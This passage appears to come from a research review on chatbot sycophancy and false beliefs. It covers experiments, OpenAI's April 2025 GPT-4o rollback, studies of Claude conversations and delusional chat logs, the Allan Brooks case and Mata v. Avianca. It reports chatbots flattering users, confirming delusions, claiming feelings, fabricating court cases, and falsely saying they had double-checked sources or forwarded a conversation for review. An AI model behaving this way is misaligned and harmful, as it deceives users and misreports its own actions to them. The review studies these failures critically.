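Agreeing with participants made the chatbot seem less authentic if it also praised them, but more authentic if it didn't. Perceived authenticity was associated with trust, so Sun and Wang conclude that open flattery can lower trust while plain agreement raises it. One participant compared the flattering version to a "yes man". Another, who used the neutral, agreeing version, thought it agreed because the participant's arguments were good.

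The evidence for this pattern is modest. The contrast between the two rows is statistically significant (p = .033), but judging by the reported standard errors, neither row's difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. The praise was also less obvious than the researchers intended. Participants rated the praising chatbot 4.97 for how complimentary it was and the neutral one 4.81. Separately, praise increased trust by giving participants a stronger sense of dealing with another person, so the total effect of flattery on trust could be positive or negative.

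The experiment found no significant overall change in attitudes to self-driving cars. Among people who started with a positive or negative view, 73% of those who used the neutral, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened it, compared with 57% of those who used the neutral, balanced one. Sun and Wang treat this result as exploratory. Because the figures include people whose views stayed the same, they don't show that agreement made people more extreme.

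Cheng and colleagues varied the style of chatbot replies about imagined quarrels. The reply's verdict affected how right participants thought they were, but a friendlier style, with phrases such as "Hey there", did not. The friendlier style raised their trust in the model's morality when the reply criticized them, but not when it took their side.

Agreeing with a user's factual errors can also reduce trust in a chatbot. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, those who used a model that agreed with false beliefs showed trust in it only 58% of the time, and said they trusted it less after the task. Users who can recognize an error have a reason to distrust a chatbot that endorses it. Most of the machine-learning students could not recognize the errors, and rated the sycophantic chatbot as highly as the ordinary one.

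### Half-believed conspiracy theories

A chatbot can also strengthen a belief that the user holds only tentatively. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, January 2026) reports three experiments in which GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The 2,724 Americans in the analysis had all rated the chance that their theory was true between 25 and 75 out of 100 before sending the model up to ten messages.

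The table shows the average change in belief.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate information | +4.8 | −11.2 |

OpenAI's safeguards made no significant difference. The accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for a theory by more than half but left arguments against it about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model stopped promoting the theory, often because it had begun to present accurate facts that undermined the theory. But the effect also fell sharply in the remaining conversations.

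The chatbot that argued for the theory had instructions to take that side whatever the participant thought, so it was not sycophantic in the usual sense. When the safeguards were removed, participants rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theory. They rated the two chatbots as about equally biased. Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so arguing for a theory affirmed their judgement, while arguing against it challenged them. The higher rating may therefore have the same source as people's approval of sycophantic chatbots.

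When the chatbot had argued for the theory, the researchers told participants after the conversation that it had misled them, and a second chatbot corrected the first one's specific false claims. In the experiment without safeguards, belief then fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. This shows that people can abandon a new false belief when they are told right away that they were deceived. A user whose chatbot simply agrees is not told this, and may have repeated the belief to others before hearing a correction.

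The chatbot still raised belief somewhat under the accuracy instruction. Its claims averaged 90 out of 100 for accuracy, about the same as those of the chatbot arguing against the theory, so selective use of true facts probably explains much of the remaining effect. In the garlic oil example, a chatbot could similarly mention that garlic has antimicrobial properties and that oil keeps out air, but leave out that the bacterium that causes botulism grows without air.

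### Whether a rational user can spiral into a false belief

In a belief spiral, a user states a belief, the chatbot endorses it, and the user returns with a stronger version for the chatbot to endorse again. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the concern that sycophantic models could push people towards increasingly extreme positions, citing two 2026 papers, one by Chandra and colleagues and one by Batista and Griffiths. They also report evidence from Batista and Griffiths that using AI may increase confirmation bias in a task Peter Wason devised in 1960. In that task, people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, and many test only examples that fit their first guess.

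A spiral might seem to require a gullible user, but a simple calculation shows that a rational one can be vulnerable too. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from either paper. A rational user here is one who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(chatbot agrees | belief true) / P(chatbot agrees | belief false)

Suppose the user is 60% sure that garlic oil keeps for a month, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The user thinks the chatbot is impartial and would agree with a true belief 80% of the time and a false one 30%. Each agreement then multiplies the user's odds by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. In fact the chatbot always agrees, so its agreement is no evidence that the belief is true. The table shows how sure the user becomes, depending on what the user assumes about the chatbot.

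| User's assumption about the chatbot | After 2 agreements | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is impartial | 91% | Over 99% | Over 99.9% |
| It has an even chance of being impartial or always agreeing | 69% | 67% | 62% |
| It always agrees | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A user who wrongly assumes the chatbot is impartial becomes almost certain of a falsehood despite reasoning correctly from that assumption. A user with some suspicion becomes slightly more confident at first, then less confident, because an unbroken run of agreement is a sign that the chatbot agrees with everything.

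Experiments give some support to the assumption that users see the chatbot as impartial. Most of the machine-learning students did not notice the sycophancy, and people who discussed their own quarrels described the sycophantic chatbot as objective. The calculation also assumes that each agreement is independent evidence, but ten agreements from the same model in one conversation are closer to one opinion repeated ten times. A user who counted them as one agreement would stop at 80%.

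The spiral also depends on the chatbot never objecting. If the user who assumes impartiality hears one disagreement after two agreements, confidence drops from 91% to 75%. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment regularly raised points against the user's leaning, which may be why it brought people's views closer together. A spiral is more plausible with a model that gives in when the user argues back, as the GPT-5.4-mini baseline often did, because its objections can then turn into agreement.

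Suspicion protects users less when the chatbot supports their belief with true facts. They can check each fact and find it accurate, but they would also have to ask what the chatbot left out, which someone who has never heard of botulism wouldn't know to do.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether repeated agreement gradually strengthens a user's beliefs. The discussions with the four personas averaged 3.4 exchanges, those about self-driving cars took about six minutes, and the conversations about personal conflicts ended after eight rounds. A person who uses the same chatbot every day for weeks has many more chances to have a belief confirmed, but also more chances to notice that the chatbot always agrees.

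## Evidence from deployed chat models

People sometimes risk money, relationships or a court case on what a deployed chatbot tells them. Developers' reports, chat logs and court records show what happened to some of them, but seldom what would have happened with a plainer or less agreeable chatbot, because nobody assigned users to different chatbots.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally came close to running such a comparison when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. Within days, it restored an earlier version because the new one was too agreeable. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added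 that the updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

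An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward false answers. Suppose the primary signal scores a reply that corrects the garlic mistake 0.5 higher than one that agrees with it, while users' ratings score the agreeing reply 1.0 higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the correcting reply still scores 0.2 higher overall. If they make up 40%, the agreeing reply scores 0.1 higher, and training pushes the model toward agreement.

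OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because the trial users approved of it.

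By Sunday 27 April, the company could see a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

The episode supports the claim that training on users' approval can make a model more sycophantic, as it did in Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users. But OpenAI changed several things at once, called its assessment an early one, and did not publish the weights of its reward signals or any error rates. It also gave no evidence of how many users believed something false because of the update.

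Some users notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who recognized flattery from ChatGPT's superlatives or compared its answers with other chatbots, Google searches and books. Some pretended to be someone else to see whether the answer would change. Users lost trust when answers contradicted each other. Because the study describes people who had noticed the flattery, it can't show how many others missed it. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, half of the machine-learning students missed it.

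### Warmth after the rollback

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, had a less warm tone. During its training, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. The company reported that sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to elicit them.

Many users called GPT-5 cold and asked for GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. About a week after the launch, the company made GPT-5 warmer with touches such as "Good question", and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. GPT-5.1, released in November, was warmer by default. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its count only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

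If OpenAI's tests are right, a developer can make a model somewhat warmer without making it more sycophantic, at least if the developer measures sycophancy and penalizes it in training. Ibrahim and colleagues did not penalize sycophancy when training their warm models. But OpenAI gave no figures for the August revision, and phrases like "Good question" add only a little warmth. A sycophancy test would also not detect most of the additional errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found, because those errors occurred even when the user stated no belief.

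OpenAI and Anthropic both have written policies on combining warmth with honesty. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, tells them to help users instead of flattering them. The models may adapt their tone to the user, but the phrasing of a factual question should not change the facts in the answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It rules out even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present, but lets Claude choose what to emphasize and how to phrase it kindly.

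Either policy would let a chatbot compliment the person who made the garlic oil, as long as it also corrected the storage time. Both also prohibit misleading someone with true statements. OpenAI's treats deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding as a form of lying, and Anthropic's forbids creating a false impression through selective emphasis. A chatbot that praised garlic's antimicrobial properties but left out botulism would violate both.

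However, a policy does not show how a model behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April update went out, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it needed strong tests to check whether its models followed the document.

### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, including Sharma, who also led the 2024 analysis of raters' choices. Claude models rated the conversations and summarized groups of similar ones, which protected users' privacy.

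One rating measured how likely a conversation was to distort the user's beliefs about reality. In a mild case, Claude might let a minor factual error stand. In a severe case, it confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. The researchers calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases among them. The rate doesn't measure how often Claude gives false answers, since an ordinary mistake about storing food would probably not count as severe.

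Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation. In some conversations, users claimed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The next most common problem was false precision, meaning specific answers to questions nobody could answer, such as what another person was secretly thinking. Outright fabrication was rare, so in severe and moderate cases unwarranted agreement and confidence seem to have been more common than invented facts. Each of these behaviours combines what Claude claimed with how it sounded, so the study cannot show whether emphatic agreement persuaded users more than quiet agreement would have.

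The researchers also found signs that users had accepted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations. In one group of about 50 conversations, users wrote things like "you've opened my eyes" and then appeared to cancel subscriptions, end relationships or send confrontational messages. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. These messages are closer to a measure of acceptance than most logs provide. The researchers think the true rate is probably higher, because people don't usually come back to tell a chatbot what they did. But some of these users may have been about to adopt the belief anyway, and a log of a single conversation can't show what they believed a week earlier.

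Rating errors could also greatly distort the rate of such rare events. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level could label a moderate case severe. If Claude mistakenly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, that would add 0.05 percentage points to the rate, which is most of the 0.076%. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

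To study user approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But when users had acted on Claude's advice in a way that conflicted with their values, which they often regretted, the share was well below average. Users seem to have penalized harm when they recognized it, but those who had accepted a falsehood would not have recognized the harm.

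These ratings do not show that users would have disliked a more truthful answer, because users were not given one to rate. People discussing a theory about their neighbours may also give higher ratings than people whose code has failed to run, although the researchers found the same pattern within every subject area. Users chose whether to leave a rating, so those who did may not represent all users.

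A reward model might correct for this bias in users' ratings. To test this, the team wrote 360 prompts that invited unhealthy deference or validation, generated 32 answers to each, and had a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers pick the best. Picking from more answers barely changed the rate of bad ones. The reward model therefore neither shared the apparent bias in users' ratings nor counteracted it. OpenAI described a similar difference between its user ratings and its primary reward signal, but said the primary signal had restrained sycophancy.

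Risky conversations became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued for months and the researchers do not attribute it to either model. Users also disclosed more personal distress over the same period, which may explain the rise. Newer models may also have made fewer obvious mistakes, so fewer people left ratings to complain and emotional conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

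Outsiders cannot check these results against the conversations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Santa Clara University, cautions that AI companies are more likely to publish material that makes them look good. That concern applies more to the low overall rates than to findings that embarrass the company, such as the high approval ratings for conversations that misled people.

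### Logs of people with delusional beliefs

A random sample of conversations contains few severe cases and shows each one without the user's other conversations. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere instead collected long logs from people who said chatbots had harmed them. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support organization that had documented almost 300 cases of "AI psychosis" or "delusional spiraling", according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026).

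Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, and some were with GPT-5, which also showed sycophancy. Many users believed that the chatbot was conscious or that they had made a scientific breakthrough, such as faster-than-light travel. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character.

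A language model labelled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. This figure overstates how often the chatbots agreed with false beliefs, because it includes messages that merely restated what the user had said. Such restatements made up 36% of all chatbot messages. The label for grand significance is more relevant. In 37.5% of their messages, chatbots told users that they or their ideas were very important, for example by saying that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

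Some of the false statements were about the chatbot itself. In about a fifth of their messages, chatbots claimed or implied that they were conscious or had feelings. The rest of the conversation was on average more than 50% longer after such a message than after other messages, and more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Moore and colleagues suggest that these messages might keep people talking, but people who are already deeply involved may also be more likely to prompt them.

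The researchers had no logs from people who used chatbots just as heavily without developing delusions. Flattery might be nearly as common in those people's conversations, and if so, it could not by itself explain why these 19 people came to harm.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same group's logs to study whether the chatbots had led the users or followed them. A language model marked each message as endorsing a delusion or not. The researchers then predicted each message from earlier ones:

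log-odds(message endorses a delusion) = baseline + sum over pathways (strength × remaining influence)

The user and the chatbot can each influence their own later messages and the other's, which gives four pathways. Each delusional message adds to the influence along a pathway, and the influence then fades. The half-life in the table is the number of the influenced speaker's turns until half of the influence is gone. The last column converts the average influence over all messages into an odds ratio, so 3.0 means the odds of a delusional message were three times the baseline.

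| Pathway | Strength (log-odds) | Half-life in turns | Odds multiplied by, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| User's own earlier messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot's own earlier messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 |

A user's delusional message affected the chatbot strongly, but the effect faded almost immediately. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted longer. On average, the strongest pathway was the chatbot's consistency with itself, as it tended to keep endorsing a false idea once it had endorsed it. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test both whether a chatbot avoids bad answers and whether it can recover after giving one.

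The model fitted the logs much less well without the pathway from chatbot to user. This fits the view that the chatbots reinforced users' delusions, but better prediction doesn't prove causation. If a user and a chatbot spend an afternoon on a theory about time travel, most messages on both sides will count as delusional, so each side's messages will help predict the other's even if neither influences the other. The model that labelled the messages also received the three messages before each one, which could have made neighbouring labels more alike. About a third of the user messages it labelled delusional were not delusional according to the majority of three human raters.

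The labels describe what people wrote, which they may not have fully believed. The researchers also didn't model what happened when a chatbot disagreed. Simply contradicting a delusion often doesn't work in therapy, so we can't assume that a more critical chatbot would have talked these users out of their beliefs. A controlled experiment could test this, but it would mean encouraging delusions, which the researchers rightly consider unethical.

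### Allan Brooks and repeated reassurance

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, spent about three weeks in May 2025 believing he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times reconstructed the case from his conversation with ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), he had no history of mental illness. The conversation lasted 300 hours and ran to more than a million words.

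DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* recounts that Brooks had used ChatGPT for years as an improved search engine. During this conversation it became more like a colleague to him, and on the fifth day he named it Lawrence. The chatbot told him that the new framework, which they called chronoarithmics, could have valuable real-world uses. Brooks eventually believed that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger and that its fate depended on what he did next.

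Futurism reports that he questioned this, asking for an honest opinion more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy." He may have counted each answer as new evidence, as in a belief spiral.

Adler obtained the full transcript and published an analysis of it in October 2025. He applied automatic classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop to a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages. More than 85% of them showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special. Near the end, when Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him in a helpful and reassuring tone that it was sending the conversation to OpenAI for review. It had no ability to do so, and Brooks had no way to check the claim from inside the conversation.

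Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks stop believing in his discovery. When he described it, Gemini's reply put the chance that it was real at close to zero. But when Hill and Freedman gave Gemini and Claude Opus 4 parts of the original conversation to continue, both responded much as ChatGPT had. The earlier messages therefore seem to have mattered more than the choice of chatbot. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, gave a similar explanation. According to a summary in Longreads (2025), she explained that a chatbot in a long conversation can have difficulty recognizing that its responses have become absurd and changing course.

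Askell's explanation also fits the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, in which the chatbots were strongly consistent with themselves. In Rodriguez and colleagues' tests, four models likewise corrected all of their own false replies once they saw them in a new conversation. A user who wants a second opinion would probably do better to open a new conversation, describe the idea as someone else's, and ask what is wrong with it than to keep asking the chatbot to be honest in the same conversation.

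OpenAI had finished withdrawing the April update before Brooks's three weeks of conversations in May, so he was talking to a model that the company considered more balanced. Removing one bad version did not prevent this kind of harm. But a single case cannot show how often such harm happens, or whether Brooks would have kept his belief if Lawrence had agreed with him in a colder tone.

### Mata v. Avianca

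Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, accepted ChatGPT's false assurance that the court decisions it had given him were real, a claim much easier to check. His client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart. Avianca argued that the claim came too late, and Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions that would help him. Judge Kevin Castel's sanctions order of June 2023 describes the exchange.

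Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the time limit did not apply, and it gave general statements about the law. He then asked for specific cases, and in the judge's words "the chatbot complied by making them up". One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which came with a plausible citation and an invented judicial opinion. Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find several of the cases. The court ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies, and they filed text that ChatGPT had written.

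Schwartz himself had failed to find *Varghese* elsewhere. He asked ChatGPT whether it was a real case, and it said yes. When he asked for the source, ChatGPT apologized for the confusion, claimed to have double-checked, and told him the case was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. It also assured him the other cases were real.

ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked probably did more than its polite apology to make the answer convincing. It had not checked, and unlike a human assistant, it faced no consequences for saying it had.

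Schwartz testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere, and that it had not occurred to him that it could invent one. If so, he treated it like a search engine, and his mistake looks more like trust in a machine's accuracy than a response to friendliness. But his testimony is weak evidence of what he believed, because he was trying to avoid punishment when he gave it. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty after finding that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after the court and their opponents had questioned them.

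Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material in filings. It had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025 and has continued to grow. The database shows that other lawyers have repeated Schwartz's mistake, including with later chatbots. We can't calculate an error rate from it, because it contains only the cases that a court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Courts also rarely record the conversation behind a filing, so in most cases we can't tell whether the lawyer asked for reassurance, trusted a confident answer or never read the citations.

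### How often answers are wrong and how often people check

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the largest audit of chatbots' answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to a fixed set of questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information.

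The 20% is the more relevant figure for false beliefs, since a badly sourced answer can still be true. That figure may not apply to other subjects, because news changes quickly and a model's training data does not include the latest events. The broadcasters also have an interest in showing that chatbots misreport the news, though they published their method. The chatbots refused to answer only about one question in 200, so they rarely avoided an error by declining.

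In research that the BBC published alongside the audit, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2025, 53% of the Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot.

Multiplying the audit's error rate by one of these percentages would be a mistaken way to estimate how many people believe false answers. Someone who generally trusts chatbots may still reject an answer that contradicts something they know, and a sceptic may accept a wrong answer that doesn't look suspicious. The people surveyed also did not ask the questions used in the audit, and they can't report the errors they accepted, because they never discovered them.

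Pew has better evidence on checking because it recorded what people did. It tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, nearly half of the people who could choose whether to verify a health answer did so. The two situations differ in many ways, most searches concern things that matter less than cancer, and people may have checked some summaries later or by other means. Still, a gap this large suggests that people check less when searching at home than when a researcher has asked them to evaluate an answer and put a verification button next to it.
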